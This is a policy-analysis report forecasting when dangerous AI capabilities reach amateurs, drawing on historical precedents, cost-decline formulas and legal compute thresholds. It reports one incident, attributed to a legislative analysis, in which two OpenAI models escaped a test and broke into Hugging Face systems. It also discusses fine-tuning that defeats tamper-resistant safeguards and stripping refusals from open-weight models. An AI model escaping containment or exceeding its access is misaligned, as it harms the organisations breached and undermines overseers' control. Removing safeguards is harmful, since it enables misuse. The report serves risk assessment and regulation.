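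Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive further training. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported a method that held for up to 5,000 steps of such training. Within months, Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack could defeat it. O'Brien and colleagues later judged that safeguards added after the main training had generally struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps. It therefore matters how many different attacks developers tried, because surviving many steps of one attack shows little about whether a safeguard would survive another.

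Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its high-risk level. In biology, it was slightly better than existing open-weight models. These results were evidence that the release would add little to what attackers could already do.

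The study measured the danger but didn't make the model harder to alter, so it doesn't show how many training steps a safeguard could withstand. It also covers only what one expert team could achieve with the methods of mid-2025. People have kept finding ways to get more out of existing models, and released weights can't be recalled, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges. The test is much more useful before release, when a developer that gets a worse result can still decide not to publish the model.

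Websites can also remove altered models. Three accounts supply half of the repackaged copies, so acting against a few uploaders would affect much of the supply. Hugging Face has since removed one of the three, which had published 936 copies, but 10a Labs says other people's copies remain available. In early October 2026 the site also took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, but another altered version by the same uploader stayed up. Removal may still delay someone who doesn't know where else to look. The maker of the automatic tool told NPR that he was working to keep it available if the platforms start removing altered models.

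## Choosing a precedent for a new capability

Face-swapping reached amateurs two months after it was first demonstrated, while cracking 512-bit RSA keys took 16 years to reach them. A forecast based on a historical lag therefore depends mostly on which case the forecaster chooses. The table lists the two best-documented key-cracking attacks separately.

| | DES keys | 512-bit RSA keys | Sharing songs | Face-swapping | Removing refusals |
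|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | By 1977 | 1994 | 1991 | About 2012 | March 2023 |
| First demonstration | 1997 | August 1999 | August 1996 | November 2017 | May 2023 |
| Amateur | 2012 | October 2015 | June 1999 | January 2018 | August 2023 |
| Widespread harm | None recorded | None recorded | By August 2000 | Mid-2019 | No count exists |
| Feasibility to demonstration | 20 years | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years | 2 months |
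| Demonstration to amateur | 15 years | 16 years | 34 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| Amateur to widespread harm | | | 14 months | 18 months | |
| Last input to arrive | A pay-to-crack website | Automated software | Search across users' songs | A program that needed no coding | An altered copy that ran at home |

In the RSA column, the date for novices is July 2009, when a patient hobbyist broke a key ten years after the demonstration. People could have used rented chips to remove a model's refusals before March 2023, but the first chatbots built on LLaMA, whose refusals people later removed, appeared only that month.

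A convenient tool or service came last in every column, partly because the amateur date is defined as requiring a ready-made tool. It is more useful to compare what the toolmakers had been waiting for. For both kinds of key, they needed cheap computing, which arrived around 2009. Face-swapping needed a method, and removing refusals needed a company to publish a model. By about 1997, little was missing for song-sharing except a program like Napster.

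### What made the lags long or short

Computing was the main cost only for the keys. This made the wait long, but it also let people predict fairly well when the price would fall. In the other cases, many amateurs owned good enough hardware by the first demonstration or soon afterwards.

The choice of precedent also depends on whether other people can copy the result once someone has paid for it. Factoring a cryptographic key breaks only that key, so the attacker has to pay again for each new victim. A face-swapping program or an altered model costs its maker something once and later users almost nothing. When the result can be copied this way, the relevant budget is that of the richest person or company willing to give it away, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion.

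Tools differ in how much work they leave to the user. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) describes a theoretical paper as less "misuse ready" than a mature software package. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, add that finished software attracts people with weak motives, who deceive others online just for fun. Their example is Face2Face, a system for transferring facial expressions, which nobody had turned into an easy-to-use product three years after it was first demonstrated.

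An easy program for making the Reddit face-swaps appeared within two months. The difference is probably due to demand. Thousands of people wanted pornographic videos of actresses, and some of them could write software, while few people want to factor a stranger's key. Strong demand shortens both the wait for a tool and the time it takes to catch on.

Harm may also require further steps. Forging a signature with a 512-bit key was only one part of a break-in, whereas a sexual deepfake does harm as soon as someone posts it. Ovadya and Whittlestone divide the route from an ability to regular misuse into three stages. Attackers have to know about the ability (awareness), get it working (deployment), and find it worth the effort and risk (sustained use). Deployment is easier if the ability fits into something criminals already do. People running fake accounts, for example, could replace stolen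 photographs with computer-generated faces, which a reverse image search could not expose.

These five causes fit the table well, but they would, having been drawn from it.

### Two cases where harm was slow or rare

All four cases are here because the ability reached amateurs. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, and *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how it misleads. Many scholars had concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept workers' organisations weak. Geddes scored repression in a much larger set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones. Repression explained only 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative.

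The equivalent test is to look for abilities that became cheap without amateurs then doing much harm. Eavesdropping on mobile phone calls is a good example because computing power was at first the obstacle. GSM, the standard most of the world's mobile phones used in the 2000s, encrypts calls between the phone and the tower, usually with the A5/1 cipher. Willis (2010), in *GSM encryption crack made public*, reports that ten of the 64 bits in the cipher's key were zero in all known networks, which left 54, two fewer than in a DES key. Meyer (2011), in *Breaking GSM with rainbow Tables*, describes a 2008 demonstration that broke the encryption in 30 seconds with $200,000 of hardware.

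In December 2009 the researchers Karsten Nohl and Chris Paget announced that volunteers had done in advance most of the computing needed to find the key to a recorded call. About 40 ordinary machines with graphics cards had spent three months making lookup tables, which anyone could download free. The tables took up 2 terabytes, rather than the 128 petabytes a complete table would have filled, because they stored only the two ends of long chains of values and the attacker's computer worked out the middle when needed. Willis estimated that the radio equipment cost less than $3,000.

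People could now copy an attack that had needed expensive hardware. Based on the four cases, a forecaster might have expected amateurs to be listening to calls within a year or two. GSMA, the network operators' trade body, had already objected that an attacker must first pick the call out of the radio traffic and record it. It suspected that the researchers had "underestimated its practical complexity", and it was right, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

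van den Broek (2011), in *Eavesdropping on GSM*, tried the cheap equipment. In most networks a call jumps to a new frequency after every burst, and a burst lasts about half a millisecond. The towers he observed sent the instructions for the jumps in encrypted form. An eavesdropper could record the whole band and sort it out later, but that meant handling up to 200 megabytes a second, too much for most PCs of the time. A year after the tables came out, he reported little practical eavesdropping except by law enforcement.

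Criminals attacked GSM on a huge scale, but they didn't need the tables. GSM phones don't check that a tower is genuine, so a fake one can send them messages that appear to come from a bank. *FBS-Radar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports that a fake tower cost $700, fitted in a car and could earn its owner up to $1,400 a day. Phone users in China received 2.9 billion spam and fraud messages from such towers in 2013 and 5.7 billion in 2015. Seven years after the tables' release, Li and colleagues knew of few public reports of illegal interception devices in the country. Silent eavesdropping leaves no trace for a victim to report, so its true extent could be larger. Criminals still use fake towers. The Council of Europe's *Serbia* describes two arrests in December 2025 for card fraud with an improvised one.

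3D-printed guns spread slowly among criminals. In May 2013 an American group published the files for an almost entirely printed pistol, and people downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. Within a week two British journalists had printed the parts on a £1,700 machine and carried them onto a Eurostar train. Politicians and newspapers warned of hijackings and assassinations. *Printing Terror*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found that these had not happened in the following decade, though it identified 35 incidents in which right-wing extremists had made, sought or planned to make printed guns.

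Dass, in *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, collected 165 cases of all kinds up to March 2024 and found a marked jump between 2020 and 2023. Twenty involved the far right, and someone fired the gun in only one of those. Dass attributes the limited use to the considerable time and skill it still takes to make a working gun, and to the ease with which many groups can get ordinary guns. Most far-right cases were in Europe, where a black-market gun costs around £5,000 and a printed one a few hundred pounds at most.

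The counts vary a great deal with what they include:

- The news site 3DPrint.com, in *Daring AM*, counts at least 342 arrests worldwide between 2013 and mid-2024, of which 142 were in 2023.
- Police Scotland (2025) recovered two printed guns in five and a half years.
- The US firearms agency counts all privately made guns, including those assembled from kits. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* reports that the number recovered in crimes rose by almost 1,600% between 2017 and 2023. They were still only 4% of the crime guns traced in those years, according to the campaign group Everytown (2026).
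- New York police seized 10 home-made guns in 2020 and 293 in 2025, again including kits. Kriegstein (2026), in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*, puts them at about 6% of all guns seized in the city so far that year.

Both technologies had free files, modest costs and plenty of publicity, but attackers still faced a difficult practical step, and many had an easier way to get what they wanted. The four main cases don't show the effect of having an alternative, because few people in 1999 or 2018 had an easier way to get free songs or fake videos.

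### A procedure, with two examples

1. Define the ability, the defences it has to beat, and the two dates the forecast should connect.
2. List everything an amateur would need, from hardware to a way of getting paid.
3. Cross out whatever amateurs can already get, and decide which of the remaining inputs will take longest to arrive.
4. Choose the past case in which the same input was scarce, and use the lag that began when that case was at the same stage.
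5. Ask whether attackers already have an easier method. If they do, expect widespread harm later than the case suggests, or not at all.

| Scarcest input | Closest case | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable computing for each attack | 512-bit RSA keys | 10 years from demonstration for a hobbyist, 16 for a novice |
| A method nobody has invented | Face-swapping before 2017 | 5 years from feasibility, with no way to predict it |
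| A convenient program | Sharing songs | 34 months from demonstration |
| A published model | Removing refusals | Between a day and 3 months from release |
| A difficult practical step | GSM calls, printed guns | 7 years or more from the free files to common use, if it came |

Fake sexual images of private people make a useful first example because we can compare a forecast with what happened. Suppose an official had asked in January 2018, just after FakeApp came out, when ordinary women would become targets. Amateurs had the graphics card, the program, the motive and places to post the result, but they mostly lacked enough pictures of any one private person. The scarce input was therefore a program that could work from one photograph.

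The closest case available at the time was song-sharing in 1996, when the main thing missing was also a convenient program. Counting its lag of 34 months from the first deepfakes in November 2017 gives September 2020. DeepNude came out in June 2019, so the forecast would have been 15 months late. That is a large error, but the RSA case would have given 2034. For long sexual videos made from one photograph, the main thing missing today might be an open-weight video model good enough to make them. In that case, removing refusals would be the better precedent, and the lag would be counted from when a developer published such a model.

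An amateur who wants to extort money by breaking into the network of a company that keeps its software up to date needs a capable model, a copy of it that won't refuse, hardware, software that lets the model act on a network, a way in, and a safe way to collect the ransom. Copies that won't refuse now appear within days of an open release, and AISI's tests suggest that an amateur could afford to run the model. As long as no open-weight model can carry out the whole attack against a defended network, the model is the scarcest input. The closest precedent is then the removal of refusals, and by that precedent amateurs would have the ability between a day and three months after the release of an open-weight model that can. It would take longer if the model needed dozens of graphics cards, because the price of computing would matter again.

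Forecasting the date of widespread harm requires a different precedent. Even with the model available, an amateur still has to find a way in and get paid without being caught, and GSM interception is the closest case with similar practical obstacles. If intrusion follows that precedent, widespread harm will take years or never arrive. Intrusion may well spread faster, because a model can help choose victims and write the ransom demand, whereas the GSM tables didn't help anyone capture a signal. Established ransomware gangs could also add a new tool to a working business, though they aren't amateurs. But stolen passwords already get attackers into many networks, which reduces the need for anything new. It would be sensible to forecast the amateur date as a narrow range and treat the harm date as very uncertain.

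### Three errors in reading the past

Publicity is a poor guide to when an ability arrived. A fully printed gun made the news in May 2013, but Dass found none of that kind in any far-right case. Extremists mostly made later, more reliable designs that also used metal parts, so a lag counted from 2013 includes the years it took to develop those designs. Van den Broek found that media claims of successful GSM eavesdropping often went well beyond what the equipment could do. Publicity can also come too late. Pilz and colleagues note that developers may miss some of a model's dangerous abilities, which then become apparent only after wide release. Attackers might have had such an ability for months before its first public demonstration.

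Ovadya and Whittlestone warn against treating the absence of misuse so far as a sign that none is coming, because an ability nobody has misused could be anywhere between an idea in a paper and a finished tool that criminals are about to discover. In 2019, six years after the first 3D-printed pistol, the record would have looked reassuring, but the jump in cases began the next year. The feared assassinations had not happened when *Printing Terror* was published. In December 2024, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York was found with a pistol that police described as 3D-printed.

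A third mistake is to assume that lags must keep shrinking. In the demonstration-to-amateur row of the table, they seem to fall from 15 years to a few months. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) also predicted "deskilling", a steady fall in the knowledge people need as ready-made software and manuals accumulate, which would shorten lags. But the table's older cases involve keys and its recent ones involve AI, so the change in the kind of capability could explain the pattern. Voice cloning, first demonstrated in the same year as face-swapping, took five years and nine months to reach amateurs.

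### What four cases can support

If RSA represents the keys, the average lag from demonstration to amateur use is nearly five years. The lag in each of the four cases differed from that average by more than two years, so the average is useless as a forecast.

The range of two months to 16 years isn't much better. Even if the four lags were random draws from one unchanging population, the next lag would have a one in five chance of being longer than all of them and a one in five chance of being shorter, so the range would contain it only 60% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater because the cases aren't a random sample. They also aren't independent, since deepfakes and altered language models spread partly on the same gaming cards and the same website.

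The sample is even less informative about how often cheap abilities reach amateurs at all. It includes only ones that did, by design, so it can't provide a rate. Even if only half of cheap abilities reached amateurs, a random sample of four would have a 1 in 16 chance of containing only ones that did.

A single case can still disprove a general rule. Face-swapping shows that amateurs don't always need years to catch up, and GSM interception shows that free tools and cheap hardware aren't always enough for mass misuse. An analyst who wants to estimate a rate needs a different sample. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated several rules for picking cases and found that some led to valid conclusions about causes far more reliably than others. Geddes recommends defining the whole set of relevant cases and drawing from it at random if it is too large to study in full. Here that would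 mean listing abilities by the year they became cheap, before checking whether anyone had used them to do harm.

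## Estimating when amateurs can afford a capability

If computing power is the scarcest input, an analyst can use an AI capability's initial cost, the rate at which that cost falls and the buyer's budget to estimate how long the capability will stay unaffordable. The rate of decline is very uncertain for AI. The estimate also applies only to people who train their own model, but amateurs nearly always download one.

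### How training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues attribute the fall in cost to better chips, which perform more arithmetic operations per dollar, and better algorithms, which achieve more performance, such as a higher test score, with the same number of operations. They write this as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money spent on computing, *f*ₕ converts it into operations and *f*ₐ converts the operations into performance *p*. Compute efficiency describes the whole conversion from dollars to performance.

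As compute efficiency rises, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore move on to new capabilities while others catch up with the old ones. By the time $1 million buys what used to cost $100 million, $100 million buys what would have cost $10 billion at the start. The date when a fixed capability becomes affordable depends only on the access effect.

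Image recognition is a well-documented example. The cost of training the classifier mentioned earlier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell about 200-fold between 2017 and 2021, or 3.8-fold a year. By Pilz and colleagues' figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years (1.4-fold a year), and better algorithms halved the operations needed every nine months (2.5-fold a year). Together, these would cut the cost 3.6-fold a year, which nearly accounts for the fall.

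Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the operations needed to match a leading image recogniser of 2012 had fallen 44-fold by 2019. For language models, Pilz and colleagues mention OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the price fell 3.2-fold a year.

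### The formula

If the cost starts at *C* and falls by a factor of *r* each year, it is *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years. It reaches a budget *B* when *r*^*t* = *C*/*B*, which gives

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*)

Suppose a model cost $100 million to train. If better algorithms cut the operations needed by a factor of six each year, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the training cost falls each year by a factor *r* of 6 × 1.41, or 8.5. A small company or a criminal gang with $1 million could then afford to train an equally capable model after ln(100)/ln(8.5) = 2.2 years, and an amateur with $1,000 could do so after 5.4 years.

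Errors in *C* and *B* have a limited effect on the estimated date because the formula takes their logarithms. At *r* = 8.5, doubling either one moves the date by about four months, and a tenfold error moves it by 13 months. This makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in *C*, which outsiders usually have to guess. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing used to train its Claude models.

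Even the developer doesn't know the lowest cost at which a model would have gained a capability. Pilz and colleagues point out that a capability may appear abruptly even though performance rises steadily with computing power. If a company's $30 million model can't write exploits and its $100 million model can, the minimum is somewhere in between, and using the higher figure could make the forecast of when amateurs can afford the capability up to seven months late.

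An error in *r* lengthens or shortens the whole estimated wait. A cost that halves every year, as in the earlier example, takes about four years to fall from $50,000 to $3,000, but at *r* = 8.5 the same fall takes 16 months.

### How uncertain the rate is

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and is at the top of the two- to sixfold range that Bengio and colleagues give. Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They then estimated how far a model moves up the scale when its developer uses more computing power with the same methods. They attributed the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms and data.

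The middle step is the weak point, because only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models each, had enough data for it. Their central estimates of improvement are four-, five- and 20-fold a year, and with statistical error the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, used a simpler method and got a much higher estimate. For each test score, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the model that reached it with the least training, then tracks how that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

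Ho and colleagues used a similar method in an appendix and got estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about ten. They trusted it less than their main method because each capability level has only a few models, and the method always picks the one trained with the least computing power, so underestimating a single model's training compute can set the trend. Epoch AI, the research group where Ho works, mentions results as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

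The estimates of six and 60 differ partly because Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's answers, while MIRI included them. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97% of the original model's ability and took 3% as much computation to train. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, but the first to reach a capability has no stronger model to copy.

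MIRI's question is therefore more useful for forecasting misuse, though the numbers it produces are noisier and probably too high. They are probably too high because newer models often do more computation for each answer, which moves some of the cost from training to running, and because developers may have tuned these models to the tests.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of running a trained model. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. After limiting the data to open-weight models, where competition should keep prices close to costs, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold drop a year to better algorithms.

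These prices are right for estimating running costs, but people often misuse them to forecast training costs. A related error is to multiply a fall in price by 1.41 to account for better chips, which counts the improvement twice because dollar prices already reflect it. Only estimates that count operations, such as those by MIRI and by Ho and colleagues, need the extra factor.

In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Ho's personal best guess was tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The table shows how different rates would affect the cost of a model that first cost $100 million, assuming the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years.

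| Yearly fall in operations needed | Basis | *r* | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's 2026 range | 2.8 | 4.4 years | 11.1 years |
| 3-fold | Older estimate, for the first stage of training | 4.2 | 3.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 8.5 | 2.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's 2026 best guess | 14.1 | 1.7 years | 4.3 years |
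| 60-fold | MIRI, upper figure | 85 | 1.0 year | 2.6 years |

The assumption about chips matters much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts their improvement at 1.3-fold a year, rather than the 1.41 assumed here. Using that figure in the sixfold row would lengthen the wait for someone with $1,000 by less than three months.

### Why small budgets may wait longer

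The last column is the least reliable, because the formula assumes that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by retraining small models without the main inventions of the past decade. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale the paper could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Over those 11 years, the two figures work out to 2.5-fold and 1.5-fold a year. Most of the larger gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

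This result depends on a long extrapolation, since the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations and the conclusions extend to 10^23. The experiments also largely left out improvements in training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) included them and found that, with 10^19 operations (about $25 of rented computing), better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold between 2019 and 2025. Together that is a 44-fold improvement, or 1.9-fold a year. If this rate held at every scale, an amateur with $1,000 would wait nearly 12 years.

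In 5.4 years, the time given by the forecast, $1,000 should buy about 2.6 × 10^21 operations. O'Brien and colleagues used about nine times as many to train each of the small research models in their study of filtered training data. For the forecast to be right, someone would have to match the ability of a $100 million model using a ninth of the operations it took to train one of those small models. Better algorithms might eventually allow this, but a trend measured on much larger models is weak evidence that they will.

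*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may keep some of their improvements secret, which would make costs fall more slowly for everyone else. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. If leading companies keep such advantages secret, an analyst who estimates *r* from their models will predict that everyone else can afford a capability sooner than they actually can.

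### When a model fits on a home machine

For amateurs who download a model, *B* should be the budget of the richest developer willing to publish one. At *r* = 8.5, a developer with $10 million could match the $100 million model after 13 months, and one with $50 million could match it after four months. If all the large developers stopped publishing, a group with $1 million could still give every amateur the capability after 2.2 years.

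In practice, the wait has been short. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's scale of general ability, though the gap is longer on hacking tests. If training costs fall 8.5-fold a year (*r* = 8.5), they only halve in four months, so the companies that publish weights are probably spending nearly as much as the leaders or saving money through distillation.

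The model also has to fit on hardware that amateurs have. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open ones that could run on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Epoch drew a trend line through each group's scores and measured the average time between the lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score, including the next two tests | 6.3 months |
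| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI summed this up as a lag of 6 to 12 months, but warned that the lag may be longer in real use because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests. The longer lag on LM Arena fits this explanation, since its users ask their own questions and developers have no fixed set of questions to tune for.

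Longer tasks also need more memory, which limits the size of the model an amateur can run. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with 40 billion parameters, the largest that Epoch AI allowed, takes up about 22 gigabytes when compressed to roughly four bits per parameter. The text the model is processing, up to 8,000 tokens, takes about 7 more, and running the software takes 2. At 20,000 tokens, the text needs about 16 gigabytes, which leaves room for only 25 billion parameters. Some methods reduce the memory the text needs, but a break-in takes far more steps than an exam question, so the lag for hacking could well be longer than the table suggests.

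As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its research on *Open-weight models* included no newer measurement for home machines. Since the last one, the largest open models have become far too large for consumer graphics cards. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the closed models on AISI's short tests, so by this forecast home users would be almost two years behind those models. This is one speaker's forecast, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2025 lag still holds.

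Suppose a closed model that cost $100 million shows a new capability in January 2027. If open-weight models usually lag by four to seven months, one would match it between May and August 2027. An altered copy would follow within days, and an amateur with a suitable program could run it on rented chips. The capability would reach home graphics cards between July 2027 and January 2028 by Epoch AI's estimate, or around November 2028 if the lag is as long as Osman's forecast implies. The formula with a $1,000 budget gives May 2032, years after an amateur could get the capability by downloading the model.

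### What each use costs

A model that is free to download can still be expensive to use. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. At that price, an amateur with $3,000 could afford about three.

The same formula gives the wait for a lower running cost if *r* is the yearly fall in price. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, an exploit would cost $100 after 12 to 17 months. In Gundlach and colleagues' price data, the rate ranges from 31-fold a year for the most capable group of models on science questions to 1.7-fold for the least capable. The wait would be eight months at the fastest rate and more than four years at the slowest. A fixed capability starts near the top of the ranking and moves down as better models appear,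 so its price may well fall quickly at first and more slowly later.

The price of a token is a poor measure of the cost of a task. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but newer models often write far more tokens before they answer. In Gundlach and colleagues' price data, the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, as developers spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning to get better results.

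Failed attempts cost money too, so the cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. AISI's simulated break-in cost about $46 per attempt with GLM-5.2. If one attempt in 20 worked, a success would cost $920.

Running the model on a home card avoids the rental bill but takes longer. Intelligibberish (2026), a website, gives a speed of 30 to 40 tokens a second for a model with 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090, the card before the 5090. At that speed, ten million tokens take three to four days. That may not matter to a patient attacker, but someone who needs an exploit before the next browser update would have to rent faster chips.

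## How long a compute threshold holds

A compute threshold is a fixed number, like the 40-bit limit on exported encryption keys, but the computation needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. An official who relies on a threshold has to estimate how long a dangerous ability will require more computation than that number.

Amateurs train models with far less compute than these thresholds. At about $25 per 10^19 operations, $3,000 buys 1.2 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the amount at which California's law applies. A threshold can therefore affect amateurs only through the large developers whose models they use or download.

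### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and it can fine a developer or order it to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or number of users.

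California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the main duties as publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new model, sending the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. Only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must do all of this. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee.

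New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The final version covers the same models as California's law, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. Developers will have to publish a report whenever they release a model above 10^26 operations or a substantially modified version of one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the New York and California laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks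 and incident reports.

In these places, crossing the threshold mostly means that the developer has to test the model and tell the government, the public or both about the risks. It doesn't make the model illegal in any of them.

### When an ability slips under the line

The formula for training costs also works for operations. If an ability first takes *K* operations and the number needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, it fits under a line *L* after

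*t* = ln(*K*/*L*) / ln(*a*)

years. If the first model able to write exploits against fully patched software took 5 × 10^26 operations, the American line would stop covering that ability after about 11 months at a sixfold yearly fall. The EU's line would last more than twice as long.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Time until the ability fits under 10^26 | Time until it fits under 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
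| 3-fold | 18 months | 43 months |
| 6-fold | 11 months | 26 months |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 11 months |

*a* excludes falling chip prices because the threshold is measured in operations. The yearly factor of 8.5 used earlier for training costs includes them, so using it here would give nine months instead of 11.

An error in the estimate of a model's training compute matters more here than it did for an amateur's budget. If outsiders believe a model took 5 × 10^26 operations when it actually took 2 × 10^26, they will expect the same ability to fit under the American threshold after about eleven months at the sixfold rate, but it will take less than five. That six-month error is more than half the estimate, whereas it would be a small part of a five-year wait.

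The table gives the earliest date at which someone could train such a model without triggering the law. Amateurs would probably have the ability sooner, because open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four to seven months. If the compute required falls sixfold a year, an open-weight model that caught up in that time would take between 1.8 and 2.8 × 10^26 operations to train, which is still above the American threshold. Its developer would have to file a report with California and could then publish the weights.

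### Frontier models below 10^26

Some abilities first appear in models trained with less compute than the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some had used considerably less, according to IT之家. For any ability that first appeared in one of those models, the American threshold was too high from the start.

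People expected otherwise when legislators were choosing the number. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26 model, but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). Given that forecast, a 10^26 threshold looked likely to cover most of the next generation. Better methods then let Anthropic improve its models without always making the training runs that much larger.

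The disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that methods found since then had cut the compute needed about threefold. If he is right, a developer using the new methods could already train a model as strong as Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations, and the erosion shown in the table would have happened within a year or so.

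McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left a July 2026 incident outside the rules. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

### Ways around the count

Developers and users can make a model more capable without a new training run above the compute threshold. The laws count some of these methods but not others.

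| Method | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Long further training by the same developer | Counted | Counted |
| Changes by someone else | Only above a third of the original computation | Counted in the total, but aimed at developers |
| Distillation | Training the new model and generating its data | Training the new model |
| More computation at run time | Not counted | Not counted |
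| Downloading the weights | Not counted | Not counted |

Legislators anticipated that a developer might put a base model it already has through a long second stage of training, as Z.AI did when it built GLM-5.3 on the base model of GLM-5.2. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 adds the compute used in the original run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 3 × 10^25 on improving it has therefore exceeded the threshold, though neither stage would have done so alone.

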